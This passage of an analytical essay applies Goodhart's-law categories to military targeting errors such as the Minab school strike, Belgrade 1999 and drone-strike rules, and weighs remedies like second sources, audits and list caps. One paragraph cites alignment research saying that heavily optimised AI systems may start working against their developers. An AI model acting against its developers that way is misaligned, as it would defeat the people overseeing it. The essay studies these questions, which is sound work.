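*Regressional Goodhart* would mean that the school reached the list because a demand for more targets let in weaker entries. That is possible. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and that it is unclear whether the school was among them. But the naval base next door was a top priority and would have been on even a short list. Weaker entries should also be most common when a force is running out of targets. Central Command was reportedly running out in July, but missiles hit the school on the first day.

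*Extremal Goodhart* fits better. The record was right when the building stood inside the base, and the force used it after conditions had changed. The Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on missiles, but President Trump made it one of the war's main targets. If the agency kept its missile files in better order, planners were working in a less reliable part of the database than the one they knew, which would strengthen this reading. Nobody has published error rates for the two sets of files, so this is a guess. The simpler explanation is that the record went out of date, which would have happened without any search for targets.

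*Causal Goodhart* doesn't fit the first missile, because American forces did not build the fence or the new entrances. It may fit the second, because if the principal moved the children after the first explosion, the attack had changed who was in the prayer room.

*Adversarial Goodhart* would require someone to have misled the Americans, who took a real school for a naval building. The school had painted walls and a website, so nobody was hiding it. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran used schools to launch attacks, but a government that disguised a naval building as a school would want the Americans to take it for a school, which is the opposite of the mistake they made.

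None of the labels therefore fits well, which supports the objection that some failures involve no optimisation of the proxy. Such failures can arise from volume alone. Suppose, using invented rates, that one target record in 500 is out of date in a way that endangers civilians, and that a check against recent pictures catches nine in ten of these records. Among 13,000 targets, 26 records would be dangerously out of date. Two or three would get past the check, and without it all 26 would get through, even though no one was ranking targets or trying to raise a number.

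#### Baker's explanation

Baker blames the bureaucracy of targeting. He argues that any organisation that runs on formal procedure needs people who notice when a category no longer fits the case in front of them. The organisation can't admit this, because its authority depends on appearing to follow rules, so the work of interpretation goes unrecorded. Reformers then mistake this work for inefficiency and remove it. By 2024 the US Army's stated goal for Maven was a thousand targeting decisions an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per decision. The school appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, and Baker writes that nobody searched.

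This is close to what earlier sections called literal application, but Baker adds an account of how the judgment gets lost. His comparison with NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports it. Drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, Baker explains that analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav arms agency but no coordinates. They estimated its position from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres from the agency. That building had recently become the embassy. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database had the old address. Each review relied on the one before it, so one error looked like several independent confirmations. Something similar may have happened at Minab, where staff reviewed the building repeatedly and some expected the software to do the checking.

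Baker also cites a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British officers led some shifts in the air operations centre. They took longer to reconsider risks before approving strikes, and on their shifts there was no friendly fire and no significant collateral damage. Baker takes this as evidence that the delay caught mistakes. But the British also worked under tighter rules, which would have excluded some dangerous strikes however long the officers took to decide.

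His emphasis on speed explains only part of Minab. The analyst's note went unread for more than six years, nearly all of them before the war. Dolos' *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that Maven may have made the rush to a thousand targets possible, but that an old database entry is the likelier cause of this mistake. The two explanations are compatible, because the bad entry went uncorrected through years of slow, routine work, and the haste of the first day then removed one of the last chances to catch it.

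If so, Goodhart's law may still apply to the campaign. Commanders who treat targets struck per day as a sign of success have a reason to shorten the checks that would reveal a stale record. Any such pressure would come from a count for the whole campaign, and the unpublished report might settle whether it affected this target.

### When nobody knows who the dead were

Even a failure that clearly involves a proxy can be impossible to classify. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes in January, and 80 hit a fighter. In June it carries out another 100, and only 50 do. Forty of the June strikes are as accurate as before and hit 32 fighters, while the other 60 hit only 18. The name of the failure depends on what those 60 have in common:

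- If they were on people who scored below January's threshold, the cause is a longer list, and the error is regressional.
- If they took place in a district that the force had just entered, the failure is extremal.
- If they were on people whose suspicious phone calls followed an earlier strike, it is causal.
- If they relied on a sign that fighters had learned about and passed to civilians, it is adversarial.

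The monthly totals are the same in each case. To find the cause, an auditor would have to know who each of the 100 dead was and why the force chose him. More than one cause can also apply at once, as when a force lowers its threshold in the same week that it enters a new district. If the force records every dead man as a fighter, it won't notice that anything has changed.

Lewis told O'Connor that the main danger is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In February 2024 the American military struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. After Airwars investigated the death of a man in those strikes, a spokesperson said that the military cannot tell whether a specific strike relied on machine learning. The *Civilian Stop Rule* article adds that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

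The best reply is that the truth is often easier to find than official silence suggests. Reporters identified the school within days from satellite images, videos and social media. According to Erfan's summary, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. He then joined Human Rights Watch and visited the crater of a strike that he himself had targeted. In Colombia a court identified thousands of victims years later. But a building or a well-documented death is much easier to check than an unknown man in a car, so the reply is weakest for signature strikes, which depend most on proxies.

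Knowing who died doesn't always settle the cause. Nobody disputes that the people on the airliner the Vincennes shot down in 1988 were civilians. But Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification, while Crootof writes that the ship's combat system gave the aircraft the icon of an Iranian fighter and the crew deferred to it. The two accounts can't both be right, and they lead to opposite conclusions about how far to trust such software.

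### Overlapping labels

Alignment researchers have criticised the categories themselves, and much of their criticism has appeared on online forums. Krakovna and Kumar doubted their own border between regressional and extremal Goodhart. The invented territory with its 1,000 reporters and aid workers shows why. The highest scorers there were mostly civilians. This failure could count as regressional, because the score contained a large error for people in those jobs, or as extremal, because the people at the top of the scale were of a different kind from those in the middle. The choice depends on whether the force's test sample had included enough reporters and aid workers to reveal the problem.

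Adversarial Goodhart also overlaps with the other three categories, because it is defined by who broke the link between proxy and goal rather than how it broke. For example, when a fighter gives his phone to a farmer, an analyst could describe the result as a change of regime without mentioning the fighter.

Two careful people can classify the same failure differently if they use different schemes. When a Ukrainian drone crew hits an already disabled tank to earn points, that is a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, and so adversarial, because the ministry sets the reward and the crew has its own aims. Krakovna and Kumar would call it specification gaming, which they class as extremal. The staged combat deaths in Colombia are also a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, but in Krakovna and Kumar's they are closest to tampering, and so causal.

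Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category depends on who else has an interest in the proxy, while Krakovna and Kumar classify failures by the stage at which behaviour diverged from purpose.

A later typology from the forums instead sorts failures by three features of a causal diagram, which are structure (which factors influence which), function (the form each influence takes) and randomness (how chance varies around it). A longer list that lets in more error is mainly a matter of randomness. Rifles that are weaker evidence in one district than in another are a matter of function. Calls about a burial are structural because the strike has created a new causal path to the phone records. A fighter who swaps SIM cards also changes the structure.

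This describes the failure more precisely, but it groups the grieving family with the evasive fighter. The difference matters in war because the fighter will respond to whatever the force does next and the family probably won't.

The overlap is a serious fault if the aim is to put each case in exactly one category. It matters less if an investigator uses the labels as competing explanations, each of which predicts evidence that the others don't. The table lists that evidence. It includes rows for literal application and a changed goal because investigators can mistake either for a Goodhart effect.

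| Explanation | Evidence that would identify it | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Mistakes occur about as often as in a checked sample from the same population at the same threshold | The force did not rank or select people by a score, or mistakes far exceed the sample's rate |
| Extremal | The criterion works where the force tested it and fails in a new place, period or range of scores | Mistakes are just as common under the original conditions |
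| Causal | Mistakes rise after the force's own strikes, orders or counting rules, and only among the people these affected | The same rise appears in similar areas where the force did nothing |
| Adversarial, without a reward | People hide, plant or fake the sign after they learn that the force uses it | The people whose behaviour changed had no way of knowing about the criterion |
| Adversarial, cobra effect | Reported results rise with the reward, while an outside count does not | The outside count rises just as much, or the distortion was as large before the reward |
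| Literal application | The mistakes fit the written rule exactly and continue when nobody wants more targets | Reviewers regularly departed from the rule in similar cases |
| Changed goal | A dated order accepts the harm in advance, and deaths match the forecast | Deaths far exceed what leaders had allowed and forecast |

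## What remedy does each failure call for, and what happened when one was tried?

After working out why a run of strikes went wrong, an auditor still has to choose a remedy, and a remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. Armed forces have tried several remedies in real wars, with mostly encouraging results, but in every case something else changed at the same time, so the results may not be due to the remedy.

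### Matching the remedy to the cause

Regressional error calls for a second source whose errors are unrelated to the first's. In the invented territory, a threshold of 2.5 gave a list of 7,640 names, 61 per cent of them fighters. Suppose analysts check every name against an unrelated source that confirms 80 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians. About 4,000 names remain, and 92 per cent of them are fighters. Raising the threshold to 3.5 gives almost the same precision, but that list has about 1,000 fighters instead of 3,700. The gain disappears if both sources draw on the same phone. The force also has to keep the threshold fixed, because the error rate it measured applies only at that threshold.

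The remedy for extremal failure is to keep the system from acting outside the conditions it was tested in. Under this rule, the Air Force's missile-finding program would have given no answer for a camera angle it had not been tested on.

For causal failure, someone other than the striking unit should decide who the dead were. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, by the American defence research organisation CNA, suggests that official counts of civilian deaths may be too low because such deaths are hard to recognise from the air. If so, a more honest crew watching the same video would not help much. The assessor needs other evidence, such as hospital records or relatives' testimony.

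When an enemy adapts to the targeting criteria, the remedy is to keep them secret and vary them. A gamed kill count calls for auditing the count or no longer rewarding it. An audit can cover a small share of reports if nobody can predict which ones will be checked. For example, if an officer gains one point for each false kill, and auditors check one report in ten at random and take away 20 points for each fake, his average penalty per false kill is two points, twice what he gains. This works only if the auditors can recognise a fake and somebody enforces the penalty.

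Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses many of these remedies as they apply to schools and companies. David Manheim, who also co-wrote the paper on the four effects, warns that secrecy wears off as people see who gets rewarded, and that it damages trust. Officials whose own performance depends on the results may also leak the measure. The remedies conflict in other ways when a force applies them to targeting:

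| Failure | Remedy | What the remedy can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Independent second source, fixed threshold | An enemy can learn a rule that never changes |
| Extremal | No strikes outside tested conditions | Fighters can move to where the force holds its fire |
| Causal | Outsiders label the dead | Commanders may start rewarding the more trusted count |
| Adversarial | Secrecy, changing criteria | Outsiders can't audit, and each change makes the last error rate obsolete |
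| Cobra effect | End the reward or audit it | Units may make less effort, and an open audit reveals the criteria |

The conflict over secrecy is the most serious. Hiding the rules from the enemy also hides them from the courts, reporters and relatives who might expose a mistake. A force could reduce the conflict by publishing its error rates but not its criteria, since a fighter learns little from hearing that 12 per cent of the dead were civilians. Changing the criteria also makes error rates harder to estimate. If a force checks 300 names under one set of criteria, the margin of error on a 10 per cent error rate is about 3.4 percentage points. If it alternates between two sets and splits the sample evenly, the margin for each widens to about 4.8.

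### Afghanistan, 2009

On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive limiting air strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* quotes his warning against "winning tactical victories—but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians and alienating the population. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghan civilian deaths in 2009 were most since invasion, U.N. says* reports that he ordered troops to break off a fight with insurgents if it put civilians at risk. This remedy limited what soldiers could do after identifying a fighter, rather than improving how they identified one.

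The first figures looked spectacular. Los Angeles Times (2009) reported NATO's count of civilian deaths from the start of July to late August:

| | Caused by Western forces | Caused by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 151 | 210 |
| 2009 | 19 | 249 |

Deaths caused by Western forces fell by 87 per cent, but the two periods were unusual. The 2008 period included the strike on Azizabad. Without it the fall is still between 69 and 84 per cent, depending on whose count of the dead is right. The 2009 period ended just before 4 September, when an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz killed dozens of civilians. The German colonel who called it in had met the wording of a rule meant for soldiers under fire by reporting troops in contact with the enemy, although no soldiers were near the tankers.

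The decline over the full year was more modest. UNAMA's *Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* (2010), from the UN mission in Afghanistan, attributes 596 civilian deaths to Western and Afghan government forces, down from 828 in 2008. Deaths from air strikes fell 35 per cent, from 552 to 359. Half of 2009 came before the directive, so these figures probably understate its effect. The number of foreign troops was also growing, which would normally have brought more civilian deaths. However, insurgents killed more people than in 2008, and total civilian deaths were the highest since the invasion.

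Officers may also have applied the rule more strictly than McChrystal wrote it. When his successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive in 2010, he barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, according to the NATO-led force (ISAF 2010).

### "Near certainty" in Pakistan and Yemen

In May 2013 President Obama announced a stricter standard for drone strikes outside declared war zones. Officials had to show that the target posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans and could not feasibly be captured. They also had to be nearly certain of the target's identity and that no civilians would die. The older standard was "reasonable certainty". Requiring a positive identification directly addresses the weakness of signature strikes, which target people without identifying them.

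An archived article on Airwars gives the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's counts for Pakistan. Before the speech, 371 strikes killed between 416 and 953 civilians. After it, 42 strikes killed between zero and six. At the earlier rate, those 42 strikes would have killed between 47 and 108 civilians.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tried to measure how much of the fall the policy caused. Former officials told them that the administration had adopted the standard well before announcing it, so they dated the change to July 2011. The monthly averages on either side of that date are:

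| | Before July 2011 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Share of the dead reported as combatants | 69% | 95% |

They then fitted a trend line to the data on each side of the cut-off date and measured the jump between the lines at that date, a method called regression discontinuity. Their main estimate is about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, and a longer window around the date gives about 8.5. In their most cautious test, neither figure is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

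The cut-off date is a bigger problem. Raman and colleagues confirmed July 2011 partly by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend broke, and a search like that tends to find a large jump, whatever caused it. The average before the cut-off also includes 81 deaths in October 2006, about 13 per cent of all civilian deaths in that period.

About 4.6 of the 10.2 fewer civilian deaths a month came from striking less often, since 3.2 strikes a month at the earlier rate of 2.3 civilian deaths per strike would have killed about 7.3 civilians. The other 5.6 came from killing fewer civilians per strike. Raman and colleagues found no sudden jump in the number of strikes at their cut-off, but they acknowledge that the most dangerous targets were already dead and that militants may have changed their behaviour.

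They describe the rise from 69 to 95 per cent as better precision in hitting the intended target. But the figure measures the share of the dead whom no report called civilians, so killing an unknown man whom everyone assumed to be a militant would also raise it.

The standard also depended on what officials believed. The disputed strike on the convoy near Rada in Yemen came seven months after the speech. In 2015 the CIA killed two hostages in Pakistan without knowing they were there. It also killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi without knowing he was there, which is hard to reconcile with near certainty about identity. The evidence that the standard worked comes mostly from Pakistan.

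### Colombia after 2008

Colombia's army changed its rewards and began punishing officers at nearly the same time. Late in 2007, after the government revoked its decree on bonuses, a ministry directive ranked surrenders above captures, and captures above kills. In 2008, after the Soacha murders came to light, the army dismissed 27 officers and soldiers. Killings of civilians passed off as guerrillas fell by about 95 per cent in the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used.

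New priorities alone were probably not enough, because the killings on the Caribbean coast peaked after the ministry had begun favouring captures. They fell sharply only after officers saw colleagues lose their jobs, but by then the rewards had also ended. A smaller test of auditing comes from the brigade where General Salgado investigated the reports and reported kills fell by two-thirds.

The pressure for numbers also came back. In May 2019 The New York Times reported that the army's new commander had told units to double the number of fighters they killed, captured or persuaded to surrender. The same written orders lowered the threshold for attacking, telling units not to demand perfection and to attack on 60 to 70 per cent credibility. The army backed down after the report caused an outcry.

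### The Pentagon's plan and its cuts

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022, combined several remedies. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes its call for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. That would have given planners a second source. Staff in the regional commands also investigated reports of deaths, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

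The DoD Inspector General (2026) assessed the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions and found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had founded a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a shared database for civilian-harm records was due to start that October. Some of the delay was the department's own fault, because 15 of its components had trouble hiring and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for the actions until December 2024. GAO's *Civilian Harm*, a 2024 report by Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon had not decided what would count as improvement.

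Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), republished from ProPublica, reports that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth offered the top commanders three options for the programme: cut 65 per cent of its staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end it. Nine chose the first, and two refused all three. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership thought the programme redundant and wanted to abolish it.

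Hegseth kept far less than the commanders had asked for. The staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command's staff fell from 16 to one. (Bloomberg's account of the Minab inquiry gave Central Command's starting number as ten.) Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Center shrank from 40 people to nine, and that the Pentagon scrapped the records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, says in its annual report that it kept the Center operating throughout the year, as the law requires.

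In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The Inspector General reported in May that Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals made in 2025. Colby rejected the Inspector General's recommendation for a plan to ensure that the department complied with the law. In August, Defense One reported only that a partial revival might come soon. In September, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had sent no delegation to a meeting of the civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

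The plan never ran in full, so nobody can measure what it would have achieved. The spring 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, but the rules and the intensity of the bombing had changed along with the staffing, so the deaths can't be attributed to the staffing changes alone. The official total for 2025 also leaves out everyone killed in the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

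### A cap on the list

Alignment researchers have proposed limiting optimisation in advance, a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing which failure is coming. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can never write down exactly what they want from an AI system, or train a system that meets the written objective exactly. Some of the resulting gaps stay harmless under heavy optimisation, while in others the system starts to work against its developers' intentions. Because nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, the paper argues, developers should set the limit beforehand instead of waiting for signs of trouble. The paper is about the risk of people losing control of very capable AI, which is a different danger from a bad target list, but the reasoning about an unknown breaking point carries over.

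The nearest equivalent in targeting is a cap on the length of the list. Suppose a force decides before a war to send its reviewers no more than 100 targets a day. Headquarters can't get 400 by lowering the threshold, and the hypothetical team of 20 reviewers keeps its two hours per target. The force doesn't need to know how fast precision falls as the list grows to set this cap.

But a short list also means stricter selection by score. In the version of the territory with 1,000 reporters and aid workers among the highest scorers, a cap of 857 names would limit the list to people who score above 4, and only 40 per cent of them would be fighters. Quantilisation, an idea from alignment research, avoids this by choosing at random among the high scorers instead of taking the highest. If the force drew 857 names at random from the 3,875 people who score above 3, about 61 per cent would be fighters.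 Nobody should choose whom to kill by lottery, but a force could use one to decide which names its analysts investigate first.

A cap can also turn into a quota. Manheim describes a regulation that limited airline crews' working hours. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could, and some crews may have worked more than before. A command that is allowed 100 targets a day may likewise come to expect 100 every day.

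The *Civilian Stop Rule* article proposes limiting errors instead. It borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review was complete. This would push the military to reduce civilian harm, but only if someone outside the force counts the errors, because a force that records unknown dead men as enemies would never use up its budget.

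### What restraint costs

Commanders object that a fighter who stays off the list is free to attack again. The worked example shows how many fighters a force gives up by raising its threshold:

| Threshold raised | Civilians taken off the list | Fighters taken off the list | Fighters lost per civilian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.5 | 8,022 | 2,872 | 0.4 |
| From 2.5 to 3 | 2,357 | 2,248 | 1.0 |
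| From 3 to 3.5 | 542 | 1,378 | 2.5 |

The objection is weak when the list is long and grows stronger as the list gets shorter. The harm also depends on who escapes. A force that had insisted on identifying al-Wuhayshi before striking would have let a senior al-Qaeda leader go that day.

Restraint may also endanger soldiers. Raman and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that McChrystal's emphasis on restraint saved civilians but led to more American casualties. At the time, military spokesmen blamed that summer's record losses on the troop build-up and the push into Taliban areas, not the new rules. Both explanations fit the timing. For drone strikes away from the battlefield, Lushenko, in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, says there was no trade-off. That may be true of Pakistan after 2011, but CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* found that the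 campaign had been seriously damaging al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban since 2008, under the looser standard, and restraint sacrifices less against an enemy that is already weak.

McChrystal answered that dead civilians help the insurgents, so counting the fighters spared gives only part of the effect. Central Command made a more practical argument for its civilian-harm staff, telling Hegseth's office that their work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The example of the invented territory supports that argument. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 spares five fighters for every four civilians. Keeping it at 2.5 and checking every name against the independent source spares about one fighter for every three civilians.

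At half an hour each, the 7,640 checks would take the team of 20 reviewers 19 days, and many of the people on the list would have moved by then.
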